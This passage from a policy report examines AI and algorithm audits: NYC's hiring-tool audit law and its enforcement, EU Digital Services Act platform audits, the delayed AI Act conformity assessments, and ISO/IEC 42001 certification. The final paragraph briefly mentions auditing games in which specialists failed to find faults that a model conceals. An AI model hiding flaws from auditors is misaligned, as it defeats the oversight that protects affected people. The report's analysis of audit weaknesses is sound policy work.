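In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, whose office audits public bodies, published a review of the city's enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025. The Comptroller called the enforcement "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The city department had examined 32 companies' published audits and identified one problem. State auditors examined the same companies and identified at least 17 potential problems.

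The 17 problems concerned the quality of the audits, the auditors' independence, the data and methods, and how the companies had published the results, according to Timko and Schmidt's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. (Timko and Schmidt write for DCI Consulting Group, which sells these audits and produced the HireVue audits with the matching results.) The problems are potential violations, and some may have innocent explanations. The review covered only companies that researchers already knew had published something, so it could not show how many others should have done so.

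The department had an official workbook for investigating possible violations and could consult the city's technology office, but it used neither when deciding whether these companies had broken the law. The large gap between its findings and the state's is therefore at least partly due to its failure to use available help.

Enforcement depended mainly on complaints, but when state auditors called the city's 311 helpline with test complaints, 75% of the calls never reached the department. In one case, the helpline told the caller to complain to the employer accused of breaking the law. Better routing would not fully fix the problem, because the department asks complainants for the name and type of the tool, and applicants whose employer illegally gave no notice will often not know that a tool was used.

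Wright and colleagues wrote that the law gives the department no power to investigate proactively, but the Comptroller concluded that the department had this power and rarely used it.

The department replied that it saw no evidence of widespread violations and that it relied on complaints because its resources were limited. The first point is unconvincing, because neither its reviews nor its complaints system was likely to find any. The department fully accepted 10 of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations and part of another. Timko and Schmidt report that it promised to track complaints properly, consult technical experts, monitor whether employers renew their audits, and ask for demonstrations of the tools. But it declined to study why it received so few complaints, to set up a process for finding violations without complaints, or to fully investigate the potential violations that the state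 auditors had identified.

In 2026 the department gained a new commissioner, Sam Levine, who used to run consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission, and more money and staff from the new mayor, Zohran Mamdani. In *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026), the law firm WilmerHale tells clients that the department also has a new research and analytics division and that algorithmic decision-making is among Levine's early priorities, and it advises them to list their automated hiring tools. But the department's first actions in 2026 mainly concerned hidden fees, subscriptions and delivery workers' pay, according to Gibson Dunn's *New York City DCWP Adopts Aggressive Enforcement Posture Under New Leadership* (2026). By October Levine was presenting a strategy for AI that emphasised enforcing existing laws, according to The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation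 and protections*.

The rules have changed less. New York City Council's *Local Law No. 25* (2026) orders a study of how automated tools affect the city's own employees, including in hiring, but does not amend Local Law 144 of 2021. The department now has more capacity to enforce that law, but it would still have to work out which of the employers that have not posted an audit are covered.

### The case for a narrow first law

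Supporters of starting early can point out that the law created a working market for audits. Within about 16 months, at least 11 firms had audited tools from 22 vendors, and employers that wanted an audit could evidently buy one. The law also produced public results that researchers could check for mistakes, which confidential audits do not allow. Wright and colleagues, who are critical of the law, credit it with creating business for auditors and giving the public more information about some of the tools.

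This is a fair defence, but the audits required only modest skills. An auditor who has the data can calculate selection rates in a spreadsheet. The New York market is therefore weak evidence about whether there are enough people to do more demanding work. Surveys of auditors address that question more directly.

Some of the law's faults would be easy to fix. Gerchick and colleagues recommend that employers submit each audit to the regulator before using a tool, in a standard format that identifies the software version, and that the regulator keep every report on a public website. This would end the long searches and stop old results from disappearing, but it would not affect employers that consider themselves exempt. To give the regulator a way to check those claims, the city could require employers to register every tool that scores applicants and give a reason for any exemption.

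Missing data will be harder to fix, because applicants have good reasons not to tell an employer their race, and the city can hardly force them to. Auditors could report the range of possible impact ratios instead of a single number, but for small groups the range would often be too wide to support a conclusion.

Adding a pass mark would be a risky first step. Employers now gain fairly little from a flattering audit, because they may keep using a tool whatever the result. If they could use only tools with an impact ratio of at least 0.8, they would have a much stronger reason to look for a lenient auditor or convenient data. A tool that scored applicants at random would also pass almost every time. The city would need rules on acceptable data and a way to recheck auditors' work before a pass meant much.

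## Yearly audits of large online platforms in the European Union

The European Union's Digital Services Act, a law on illegal content and other online harms, requires yearly audits of online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, such as YouTube, TikTok and Google Search. The EU publishes a list of these services, so outsiders can tell which ones must be audited, whereas in New York they usually could not tell whether an employer needed an audit. The auditors check dozens of legal duties, including several on the algorithms that recommend posts and select adverts.

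### What Article 37 requires

Article 37 of the law, reprinted in Prighter's *Chapter 3 (Art. 11 — 48)*, requires the audits. The company pays for the audit and must give the auditor access to all relevant data and premises. The fee may not depend on the result. The auditor may not sell the company related services for 12 months before or after the audit, and may not audit it for more than ten years in a row. Gujarat had a three-year limit, but auditors there were still dishonest.

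The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/436* (2024) added more detailed rules. No public body accredits the auditors, and the company itself has to check that the firm it hires is independent and competent.

The auditor reaches a separate conclusion on each duty. "Positive" means that the company complied, "positive with comments" means that it complied but the auditor suggests improvements or has remarks on the company's benchmarks, and "negative" means that it did not comply. The auditor uses the same three labels for an overall opinion, which must be negative if any conclusion is negative. After receiving the auditor's recommendations, the company has a month to adopt a report explaining how it will act on them or why it will not.

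Auditors must reach "reasonable assurance", which the rules define as a high but not absolute level of confidence. In the first round they followed ISAE 3000, an international standard for assurance work other than audits of past financial accounts. Solarova, Mesarčík and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Checkbox*, list the five techniques that it takes from financial auditing. An auditor checking whether a platform acknowledges complaints about illegal content could use them like this:

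- Inspection: read the platform's policy, its records or a sample of its code.
- Observation: watch staff or software process a complaint.
- Inquiry: interview the manager responsible.
- Confirmation: ask outsiders who have complained whether they got a reply.
- Re-performance: carry out the procedure independently and see whether it works as documented.

The EU rules require auditors to test the company's internal controls and analyse the evidence for every duty. But auditors must test an algorithm directly only if they have reasonable doubts or think such tests are necessary, so an easily satisfied auditor can do much less testing than a sceptical one.

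### Failing overall while passing most duties

KPMG's *Analysis of the 2024/2025 Digital Services Act audit reports* (2026) gives the most complete count of the results. KPMG audits platforms under this law, so it has an interest in showing that the audits work, but anyone can check KPMG's figures against the public audit reports.

| | 2024 round | 2025 round |
|---|---|---|
| Services in the count | 19 | 23 |
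| Overall opinion negative | 16 | 19 |
| Overall opinion positive | 0 | 1 |
| Positive with comments, or no overall opinion | 3 | 3 |
| Conclusions on single duties: positive | 72% | 79% |
| Positive with comments | 17% | 15% |
| Negative | 11% | 6% |

Most platforms fail overall because a single negative conclusion is enough for an overall fail. If a platform had 60 duties and a 6% chance of failing each one independently, it would pass them all only about one time in 40. Failures actually cluster at some platforms, so a few more platforms pass than this calculation implies.

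The failures can also be small. In the audit of its Play app store that Google (2025) published, a partial lapse counts as negative even if the company fixed it during the audited year. X, formerly Twitter, received a negative overall opinion in 2025 because the Commission had so many open investigations into it, even though the audit reached no negative conclusion on any single duty. Readers can therefore learn very little from the overall opinion, and the conclusions on single duties are more useful.

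KPMG's percentages for single duties leave out those on which the auditor reached no conclusion. At Zalando, Facebook and Instagram, the three platforms with the most gaps, these made up 17% to 20% of the total. Results also varied a great deal from one duty to another in 2025:

| Duty | Positive | With comments | Negative | No conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Have a contact point for authorities | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
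| Keep the documents behind the risk assessment | 87% | 9% | 4% | 0% |
| Protect minors' privacy and safety | 52% | 24% | 10% | 14% |
| Assess the risks the service poses to society | 32% | 45% | 5% | 18% |
| Reduce those risks | 30% | 43% | 9% | 17% |
| Promptly tell people who report content what the platform decided | 19% | 19% | 43% | 19% |

Auditors found breaches at the companies that paid them, but mostly ones that were easy to demonstrate, such as a late or missing notification. On the open-ended duties to assess and reduce risks to society, they mainly offered comments or reached no conclusion.

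As of 1 December, the companies had not published all the 2026 reports, according to Scott and Jahangir (2026), in *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports*. Most companies now compare their child protection measures with guidelines that the Commission issued in July 2025. The guidelines aren't binding, but they give auditors a more specific criterion than the law's phrase, "appropriate and proportionate measures". Pornhub again refused to verify the age of all its visitors, arguing that this would drive people to less safe sites and endanger adults' privacy. Its auditor, FTI Consulting, rejected the argument and rated it non-compliant on protecting minors for the second year running.

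The audits have also grown in scope. Compact's *Navigating the next phase of the Digital Services Act* lists new rules on researchers' access to data and a code of conduct on disinformation among the additions for 2026.

The regime shows that auditors can carry out large yearly audits of technology companies. Nineteen services published reports in the first round and 23 in the second. Two others, Temu and XNXX, had published none by December 2025, but they had joined the list in mid-2024, so their reports were not necessarily overdue. Albert's *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?* attributes 17 of the first 19 audits to three accounting firms, EY, Deloitte and KPMG, which already had large staffs and needed to serve only a few rich clients. The audits are much weaker evidence on whether auditors could handle thousands of AI products from small companies, which is closer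 to the problem European regulators faced with medical devices.

### How auditors checked the algorithms

Solarova and colleagues compared the first-round audits of YouTube, Facebook, Instagram and TikTok on three rules about algorithms. The first requires platforms to let users change how content is recommended to them. The other two ban adverts targeted through profiling when the platform is reasonably certain the user is a minor, or when the profiling uses sensitive data, such as health or political opinions.

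| Rule | YouTube (EY) | Facebook and Instagram (EY) | TikTok (KPMG) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control over recommendations | Compared recommendations before and after changing the settings | Checked that the settings existed and were easy to reach | Could not establish whether the settings worked throughout the year |
| No profiled adverts for minors | Reported checking how the platform separates minors from adults, but gave no accuracy figures | Accepted the age that users state | Left the platform's ability to determine age unexamined because of a Commission investigation |
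| No targeting by sensitive data | Checked that advertisers can choose only from an approved list of options | Noted that advertisers are contractually responsible for their data | Tested whether the system blocks adverts with forbidden keywords |

EY audited YouTube, Facebook and Instagram, but its YouTube audit differs from the other two, so the choice of audit firm does not explain all the variation. Each audit method also misses some problems. A setting can be easy to find but have no effect, and a child can lie about their age. An advertiser who can't select a health condition might reach much the same people by selecting their hobbies.

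Solarova and colleagues observe that TikTok got negative conclusions where its auditor admitted that it lacked evidence, while other platforms passed on the basis of claims with little published support. If that pattern holds more widely, auditors who are frank about what they could not check put their clients at a disadvantage.

Solarova and colleagues saw only the public versions of the reports, and the confidential annexes may describe better tests. Their sample also predates the 2025 round, in which KPMG found no negative conclusions on recommendation algorithms, compared with 13% to 25% the year before. The platforms may have improved, but if auditors still mostly check whether a setting exists, a platform can get a better result by adding the setting without changing much about what users see.

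In *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits*, Holznagel attributes some of the weakness to what the auditors agreed to do. EY's contract with Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, stated that EY would not give opinions on how to interpret the law. EY therefore audited against the wording of the law and used Meta's definitions where Meta had supplied them. For example, the law requires platforms to suspend users who "frequently" post obviously illegal content, and Facebook defined this as seven or more violations in a year. In its report on Facebook, EY did not call any of Meta's definitions inadequate.

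The Commission's rules partly encourage this by having auditors base their criteria on benchmarks that the company supplies. Holznagel argues that auditors may use a company's measurements but must decide for themselves what the law requires. This seems right, since otherwise a company could pass by setting easy benchmarks. But audits would be less consistent if each auditor interpreted the law, at least until the Commission or the courts settled what its vague terms mean.

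EY also stated in its YouTube report that it gave no assurance of any kind on the "design, operation, and monitoring of the algorithmic systems". The report therefore contains no auditor's conclusion on whether YouTube's recommendations harm people. Holznagel found similar statements in reports by KPMG and Deloitte.

### Testing what the algorithms do

Solarova and colleagues want auditors to add behavioural tests, in which software or paid volunteers use a platform as ordinary people would and record what it shows them. To test the rule on adverts for minors, they would create one set of accounts with stated ages of 14 to 17 and another with stated ages of 18 to 25. Both sets would have the same mix of genders, countries and interests, such as gaming or fitness.

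Each account would first search for and watch videos on its assigned topic. It would then use the platform for up to an hour a day over 20 days while the auditors counted adverts related to that topic. If the minors' accounts did not receive significantly fewer of these adverts than the adults' accounts, the auditors would conclude that the platform was profiling minors.

The comparison needs work before anyone relies on it. Suppose 10% of adverts would match an account's interests by chance, and that the share is 30% for the adults' accounts and 20% for the minors'. With enough adverts, the minors' share is statistically significantly lower and the platform passes, although it is still targeting minors. A platform that obeys the rule could also fail if there are too few adverts for the difference to be statistically significant. A better test would compare the minors' accounts with accounts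 of the same age that have no viewing history, while allowing for adverts that only match the video on screen.

KPMG reports that several platforms have stopped showing adverts to minors altogether. This makes the test much simpler, because a single advert on a minor's account reveals a fault.

*Doing Audits Right?* (Sekwenz, Gsenger and colleagues, 2025) proposes another direct check, in which auditors sample posts and assess whether they are illegal or break the platform's terms. A sample taken before moderation shows what people try to post, and one taken afterwards shows what the platform failed to remove.

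Behavioural tests suit algorithms that keep changing, because auditors can run them for weeks or repeat them. Researchers can also run them without being hired by the platform. But Solarova and colleagues concede that the tests are technically demanding, that simulated users behave unlike real ones, and that other researchers have had trouble replicating earlier results. The tests also can't show whether a company has a competent compliance department or keeps proper records. Solarova and colleagues would therefore keep the existing audits and use behavioural tests alongside them.

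### How X changed its auditor

In December 2023 the Commission opened formal proceedings against X, partly over its duties to assess and reduce risks to society. X's first auditor, FTI Consulting, examined those duties anyway and gave negative conclusions on them. According to Albert, it was the only auditor in the first round to do so.

FTI found that X had not properly assessed how its recommendations, moderation, advertising and use of data affected these risks. X claimed to have a separate assessment of the risks from its use of data but did not produce it. FTI also criticised X's assessment of its policy of leaving more borderline posts online but showing them to fewer people. X counted the policy only as a way to reduce risk, but FTI expected it to also consider the harm that posts left online might do.

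X declined to carry out FTI's recommendations on these duties. It argued that the law was unclear and that the Commission was still investigating and might disagree with FTI. The law allows a company to refuse if it gives reasons.

X then replaced FTI with the accounting firm BDO. X (2025) published the second audit report, which covers 24 August 2024 to 30 June 2025. BDO reached no conclusion on the duties that the Commission was investigating, so it neither confirmed nor reversed FTI's negative conclusions.

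The sequence looks like auditor shopping, but X's motive is not known. The law allows companies to change auditors, and some other EU audit rules require them to do so periodically. AliExpress also changed auditors that year. Still, BDO belonged to the European Contact Group, an industry group that had already advised auditors to withhold conclusions in many such cases, so X could have predicted the result.

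EY, Deloitte and KPMG say they withheld conclusions because the Commission may have important evidence that they have not seen. EY wrote in its Facebook report that the Commission's investigations could present "potentially significant contrary evidence", and it reached no conclusion on 14 duties. Albert suspects that auditors also fear legal or professional trouble if the Commission later contradicts them.

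Holznagel objects that nothing in Article 37 explicitly lets auditors skip a duty because the Commission is investigating it. Confidentiality rules would let a company remove sensitive passages from the public report, but the auditor would still have to do the work. The auditors did not blame a lack of cooperation either, and EY wrote that Facebook had cooperated fully.

The law gives the auditors some support, since it allows for cases where they cannot reach an opinion and requires them to explain why. But Holznagel's argument is stronger. Reasonable assurance never required certainty, and somebody else may always have evidence that an auditor lacks. FTI showed that an auditor could reach a conclusion from the evidence it had. An open investigation is also a good reason to test more thoroughly.

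Withheld conclusions may also make the yearly figures look better than they should. The Commission tends to investigate where it suspects a breach, so auditors would probably have reached negative conclusions more often on the duties under investigation than on others. The negative conclusions X received on risk were counted in the 2024 percentages but not in those for 2025, although no auditor had found that X had fixed the problems. It is unclear how much of the overall fall from 11% to 6% is due to withheld conclusions.

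The Commission can act without an audit. In December 2025 it fined X €120 million for breaking transparency rules, based on its own findings. By the time Albert wrote, the Commission had not formally said whether auditors may withhold conclusions during an investigation.

### ChatGPT's first audit

On 31 August 2026, the Commission added ChatGPT to the list as a very large search engine. It was the first AI chatbot on the list, according to *EU places ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox under strictest digital safety rules* (Hajdari, 2026). OpenAI had declared 159.1 million average monthly users in the EU (Rijo, 2026, *ChatGPT faces EU risk rules after declaring 159.1 million users*).

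That figure counts people who use ChatGPT to search the web. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026) explain in *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* that the law now clearly covers the search function, but how far it covers conversations without a search is unsettled. They think the chat function might count as a "related system" whose risks OpenAI must assess. If it does not, an audit could cover how ChatGPT selects and cites news sources but omit much of what people use it for.

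The Commission's audit rules already mention chat features built on large language models. Under these rules, the auditor must look first at the company's own controls, then choose tests according to how robust those controls are. The rules also suggest testing algorithms with deliberately hostile inputs. OpenAI's auditor will therefore have the authority to test ChatGPT thoroughly, but could do little more than review OpenAI's paperwork, as the first auditors of other platforms often did.

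OpenAI's first audited period begins around the end of December 2026, four months after the Commission notified the company. The auditor must finish its report within a year of the start of that period, so the first audit is due around the end of December 2027. Companies have three months to publish a completed audit, according to the EU's legal database, EUR-Lex, so the public may not see the report until about March 2028.

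## The European Union's plan to certify high-risk AI, and its postponement

The EU's AI Act, in force since August 2024, requires a conformity assessment before a company can sell an AI system that the law classes as high-risk. For most kinds of high-risk system, the company does this assessment itself, without an outside body. The rules were due to start applying on 2 August 2026, but an amendment that took effect six days earlier postponed them to December 2027 for some systems and August 2028 for others, largely because the standards and authorities the rules depend on were not ready.

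### Which systems need a notified body

An AI system can be high-risk because of its use or because of the product it belongs to. Annex III of the Act lists eight areas of use: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services such as credit and welfare benefits, law enforcement, migration, and justice and elections. The CV-screening tool falls under employment. A system in one of these areas is not classed as high-risk if it poses no significant risk, for instance because it only performs a narrow procedural task. The provider, usually the company that develops the system, makes that judgement itself.

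The product route covers AI that is itself a product regulated by the EU safety laws listed in Annex I, or a safety component of such a product. The AI is high-risk only if the relevant law also requires a third party to assess the product.

Article 43 of the Act then determines who carries out the assessment. The table combines the European Commission's *Article 43*, an official guide to the original text, with the changes made in 2026:

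| High-risk system | Example | Who assesses it |
|---|---|---|
| The seven Annex III areas other than biometrics | CV ranking, exam marking, credit scoring | The provider alone |
| Biometrics, if the provider fully applies harmonised standards | Face recognition, emotion recognition | The provider or a notified body, as the provider prefers |
| Biometrics, if standards are missing or the provider applies only part of them | The same | A notified body |
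| Products under eleven EU safety laws | Software that looks for tumours in scans | Whoever the product law requires, often a notified body |
| Vehicles, aircraft and, since 2026, machinery | AI that stops a machine when someone comes too close | Nobody under the AI Act; the sector's own rules apply |

The self-assessed group therefore includes most of the uses that raise concerns about people's rights, such as hiring and welfare decisions. Even for biometrics, the need for a notified body may be temporary, because a provider can assess itself once suitable standards exist and it follows them in full. (When the police or immigration authorities will use a biometric system, a public authority takes the notified body's place.)

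A high-risk product does not always need a notified body either, because some product laws let a manufacturer skip the outside check if it follows harmonised standards. The amendment confirms that a manufacturer keeps this option when it adds AI to a product, but only if it also follows standards or official specifications that cover all the AI Act's requirements for the system.

Jacobs, Kuch and colleagues (2026) argue in *Conformity assessment procedures under the AI Act* that this reliance on product laws leads to a classification that neglects risks specific to AI. They also question whether some of the procedures suit AI systems. They work for Germany's national accreditation body, so they know the system well but are also part of it. Their objection to the classification seems sound, since two products could contain equally unreliable AI and only one be classed as high-risk, because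 an older law required an outside check of that product for other reasons.

### What the assessment involves

If the CV firm assesses itself, it follows a procedure called internal control. Annex VI, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Annex 6 Conformity Assessment Procedure Based on Internal Control*, sets out three steps:

1. The firm verifies that its quality management system meets the Act's requirements. This system consists of its procedures for matters such as design, testing, data and reporting faults.
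2. It examines its own technical documentation to decide whether the tool meets the requirements for high-risk systems. These cover risk management, data quality, record-keeping, information for users, human oversight, accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity.
3. It verifies that its design process and its monitoring of the tool after sale match the documentation.

The firm then signs a declaration of conformity, adds the CE mark that European products carry, and registers the tool in an EU database. In ISO/IEC terms, this is a first-party check. It covers far more than a New York bias audit, but no outsider takes part.

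A notified body examines the provider's quality management system and technical documentation. It can see the training and test data when necessary, ask for more tests, and run its own if the provider's tests are inadequate. It can demand access to the trained model only after other reasonable methods have failed. Its certificate lasts up to four years for an Annex III system and up to five for a product.

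A "substantial modification" to a high-risk system triggers a new assessment. If a system continues to learn after sale, changes that the provider specified in the original assessment do not count as substantial modifications. This exception resembles the FDA's advance change plans for medical AI, and both are poorly suited to general-purpose software.

The Act also lets the Commission later extend outside checking by notified bodies to the other seven areas, after considering how well self-assessment works and whether notified bodies have enough capacity. Legislators evidently expected capacity to be a constraint.

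### What had to be ready first

The assessments depend on several earlier steps. Standards have to turn the Act's general requirements into specific criteria that a provider can test against. Each member state needs a notifying authority, which designates and monitors notified bodies, and a market surveillance authority, which acts against unlawful systems. Notified bodies then have to apply for designation before they can take on providers as clients.

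| Step | Planned date | State |
|---|---|---|
| Harmonised standards | April 2025, then August 2025 | One published in October 2026, the rest in development |
| National authorities | 2 August 2025 | 9 of 27 countries had both kinds in June 2026 |
| Commission guidance on monitoring after sale | 2 February 2026 | Now due by 2 September 2027 |
| Commission guidance on combining the Act with product laws | No date in the original Act | Due by 1 August 2027 |
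| Designation of notified bodies | Rules in force from 2 August 2025 | Medical-device bodies expected the process to open in early 2027 |

JTC 21, a joint committee of the European standards organisations CEN and CENELEC, is writing the standards. The Commission requested them in May 2023, according to the European Parliamentary Research Service's *AI Act*, but the committee had finished none of them by either deadline. The EU published the final Act in July 2024, which left the committee only nine months before the first deadline to match its drafts to the law.

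The first harmonised standard is EN 18286, on quality management. Ingenieros.es' *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada* (2026) reports that the Commission announced the standard's listing in the EU's Official Journal on 19 October. The standard helps a provider with the first step of internal control but does not show whether a system is accurate or robust enough. It also does not exempt a biometrics company from using a notified body, because that exemption requires standards for the system itself.

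Private organisations write these standards, yet a company that follows them is legally presumed to comply with the matching parts of the Act. How the standards are written therefore matters to people outside the industry. In *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026), published in late November, the European Ombudsman, the EU's watchdog on maladministration, asked the Commission for more openness about the process.

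National governments were late too. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that tracks the Act, found that by 17 June 2026 nine countries had designated both kinds of authority, twelve had made partial progress and six had designated neither. Of the EU's five largest economies, only Italy had designated both. Germany's bill still had to pass both chambers of parliament.

Evidence suggests that few if any notified bodies had been able to obtain a designation. Team-NB, which represents the notified bodies for medical devices, wrote in May 2026 that designation procedures could start only after further EU and national legal acts, possibly in early 2027. On that timetable, none had yet been designated for medical AI. Taylor (2025) reported in *Euro Roundup* that Team-NB had already warned of a shortage that could "massively hinder" AI regulation.

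### From a conditional start to fixed dates

The Commission proposed the postponement on 19 November 2025, in a package called the Digital Omnibus on AI. According to Niestadt (2026), in *Digital Omnibus on AI*, a briefing for the European Parliament, the rules would apply to Annex III systems six months after the Commission confirmed that standards or other compliance tools were available, and to AI in products twelve months after. Even if the tools were still missing, the rules would apply to Annex III systems from 2 December 2027 and to AI in products from 2 August 2028.

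Parliament and the Council, which represents national governments, rejected the condition and turned the two final deadlines into fixed dates. This delayed the deadline for Annex III systems by 16 months and the deadline for AI in products, originally August 2027, by a year. Their amendment, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (Official Journal of the European Union, 2026), is dated 8 July and took effect on 27 July.

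Under the conditional start, companies could not have planned for a known date, and firms that help write the standards might have gained from working slowly. Fixed dates avoid these problems, but the standards may not be ready in time. If they aren't, Parliament and the Council will again have to choose between postponing the rules and applying them while companies find them hard to interpret. The EU has already extended its deadlines for medical devices more than once.

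The delay will also exempt some systems for longer than the new dates suggest. If a company lawfully sells at least one unit of a system before the rules apply, it can keep selling the same type and model without an assessment until it significantly changes the design. *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026), by the law firm Cuatrecasas, explains that the full obligations apply after such a change. The CV firm could launch its tool in November 2027 and stay exempt as long as it makes only small changes. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design doesn't change.

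This exemption avoids a rush to certify existing products, which was a large part of the trouble with medical devices. But it also gives companies a reason to release systems early and to describe later changes as minor.

### What changed for notified bodies

Many of the bodies that will assess AI in products already certify those products. The amendment gives them interim powers to assess compliance with the AI requirements if an authority has already checked their independence and competence against the relevant parts of the AI Act. They must apply for full designation under the Act by 28 January 2028.

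The text leaves some doubt about what happens after that date. The introduction to the amendment describes the interim power as lasting 18 months from July 2026, which would end it about six months before the rules for products apply. The binding article sets only a deadline for applications and does not specify what happens to a body whose application is still pending.

Designation under the medical device rules took 842 days on average. At that pace, a body would have had to apply in April 2026 to be ready by August 2028, and one that applied on the last permitted day would wait until May 2030. The process should be faster for AI, because bodies can reuse documents from their existing designations. A body that works under several product laws also has to apply only once.

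The amendment allows a body to submit one application under both the AI Act and a product law, but only where the product law has a matching procedure. It also specifies the codes that define what each body may assess. For example, a body that wants to certify software for reading medical scans would apply under one code for medical devices and another for AI that processes images. One category covers emerging technologies, including AI agents. The codes should help authorities match assessors to the technology, but they do not increase the number of assessors.

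Team-NB points out that less than two years would remain to designate the bodies and assess the products. If certifying medical AI takes the 13 to 18 months typical of a medical quality-system certificate, a manufacturer planning to launch a new device in August 2028 would have to start between February and July 2027, possibly before its notified body has applied for designation. The delay in standards also raises the demand for assessors' time, and Team-NB expects it to make the assessments more complex.

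The amendment partly addresses the problem of companies choosing their own auditors. The Commission's AI Office now supervises AI built into the largest online platforms and many systems that developers build on their own general-purpose models. If one of these systems needs an outside assessment, the Commission assigns the work to a notified body and can withdraw it if the body performs badly. This resembles the assignment of auditors in Gujarat, but the provider still pays the notified body directly instead of through a central fund, and there are no routine back-checks. The change will probably affect few systems, since most high-risk uses outside biometrics and products need no notified body.

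### The debate over the delay

The European Commission presented the proposal as part of a programme to make the EU more competitive and lighten regulatory burdens. It also argued that a lack of standards and authorities had made compliance more expensive than expected. The Commission estimated that the new timetable would save businesses between €68 million and €204 million, according to Niestadt.

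Business groups supported a delay but disagreed about its form. SME United, which represents smaller firms, wanted the start date to depend on when standards and guidance became available. Connect Europe and GSMA, two telecoms groups, asked for a full year after the standards were in place. CCIA Europe, whose members include Amazon, Apple, Google and Meta, preferred the fixed dates that became law. Smaller firms that answered the Commission's consultation mostly asked for guidance and simpler compliance rather than changes to the law.

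Consumer and civil-society groups objected to the delay and to much of the rest of the package. The consumer organisation BEUC said the proposals went far beyond targeted changes. Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate lobbying, and its partner LobbyControl called the wider package "an unprecedented attack on digital rights". The Commission had not prepared a separate impact assessment, saying the changes were technical, a description some stakeholders disputed.

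They objected to the Commission's proposal to stop requiring providers to register Annex III systems that, by the providers' own assessment, were not high-risk. Parliament and the Council kept a simplified registration duty. The register gives authorities a list of the companies that claimed an exemption, which New York lacks, and authorities can ask those companies for their reasoning.

The postponement had some support outside industry. The European Economic and Social Committee, an advisory body of employers, unions and other groups, broadly supported matching the deadlines to the standards. Daniel Schnurr of the think tank CERRE considered the longer timetable reasonable. The EU's data protection authorities accepted the aim of fixing the practical problems but opposed several other changes, including the removal of registration. Pressure to enforce the Act has continued since the amendment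 passed. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reported in November that civil-society groups were urging EU leaders to back full enforcement.

### Why the EU was not ready

Poor preparation caused much of the delay. Governments can choose an authority without better methods of testing AI, yet 18 of the 27 countries had not finished choosing theirs more than ten months after the deadline. The Commission could also have written "common specifications", official substitutes for missing standards, but according to the amendment, these were late too.

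Politics also shaped the response, since late standards do not explain why the amendment weakened the duty to support staff's knowledge of AI, extended small firms' privileges to larger companies or moved machinery out of the Act's direct requirements. Business groups had wanted sector laws to govern AI in all products that already had safety rules, but they obtained this only for machinery. The amendment also tightened the Act by banning AI systems that make sexual images of identifiable people without their consent.

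The hardest explanation to assess is that the requirements themselves are unworkable. JTC 21's slow progress is consistent with this. A robustness standard has to specify what counts as good enough for systems as different as exam marking and face recognition, while a quality-management standard can be based partly on those from other industries. The management standard may have come first because of this difficulty, or just because of how the committee organised its work. The nine months between the final law and the first deadline would also have been short even for an easier subject.

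The postponement is even weaker evidence about whether outside bodies can certify AI. Most Annex III systems never needed a notified body, so a shortage of notified bodies cannot explain why their rules were delayed. For biometrics and products, the EU postponed the requirements before notified bodies could show whether they were able to apply them consistently. The postponement does show that a government can pass a certification law well before it has built the institutions to run it, and that setting a deadline was not enough to get them built.

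## Voluntary certificates, pilot schemes and surveys of auditors

Companies can already buy several kinds of outside check on their AI from certifiers, without waiting for the EU. Governments and researchers have tried out other kinds on a small scale. Many of the published figures come from people who sell certificates, training or insurance, so they are better evidence of what companies will buy than of whether the checks find faults.

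### What an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate covers

ISO/IEC 42001, the management standard behind Workday's certificate, came out in December 2023. NovelVista, which sells courses on the standard, lists the parts of an AI management system in *$440M Market Growth, the Rise of ISO/IEC 42001* (2026): policies, assigned responsibilities, risk management, impact assessments, controls, monitoring, internal audits and corrective action.

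The first audit has two stages, according to the *Artificial Intelligence Management System (AIMS) Documentation Review Report* (2026), a checklist from India's accreditation board for certifiers (NABCB) that reproduces the international rules. In the first, the auditor reads the organisation's documents and judges whether it is ready. In the second, the auditor checks whether staff follow the organisation's own policies and procedures, and whether these work. The auditor interviews staff, watches them work and examines a sample of records. The rules allow other methods but do not require the auditor to run the client's AI system.

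A certificate normally lasts three years. The certifier returns for a surveillance audit in the first and second years, and audits the organisation again before the certificate expires.

Suppose the CV firm's procedures require staff to test the tool for bias every quarter and a manager to approve any result below 0.8. The auditor asks for the last four test records and finds one with a ratio of 0.6, signed by the manager with a reason. The staff have followed the procedure, but the auditor must also check whether the firm has met the objectives it set for its management system. The 0.6 would be a problem if one of those objectives was a ratio of at least 0.8. If the only objective was to test every quarter, the tool could pass.

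The certificate also remains valid through many changes to the product. The client must promptly report anything that could stop its management system from meeting the standard, such as a new owner, different key staff or a major change in procedures. It would not automatically have to report replacing the language model inside the CV tool.

Amazon's cloud business, AWS, obtained a certificate in November 2024 that covers four of its AI services, including the transcription service Amazon Transcribe. A year later, AWS announced that its first surveillance audit had produced no findings. The certificate and audit help customers judge whether AWS has working procedures for managing AI, but they don't measure how often Transcribe makes mistakes when transcribing people with a particular accent.

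### Who may issue a certificate

A second standard, ISO/IEC 42006, covers the certifiers. IEC (2025), which co-publishes it, describes it as an addition to the general rules for organisations that certify management systems. BSI's *BS ISO/IEC 42006:2025* (2025) gives "a new certification market" as the reason for special rules on staff competence. BSI is Britain's national standards body and also sells the certificates.

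According to NABCB's checklist, each auditor needs:

- education or training equivalent to a university level
- at least four years of full-time work in IT or data protection, and at least one year related to AI
- 24 hours of training on auditing AI management systems
- experience from at least ten days of auditing, or three full audits, in the past five years

A year of AI experience may be enough to judge whether a company keeps proper records, but rarely to find a fault that a model conceals, which specialists failed to do in the auditing games. The rules do require the team as a whole to understand bias, data quality and the client's technology.

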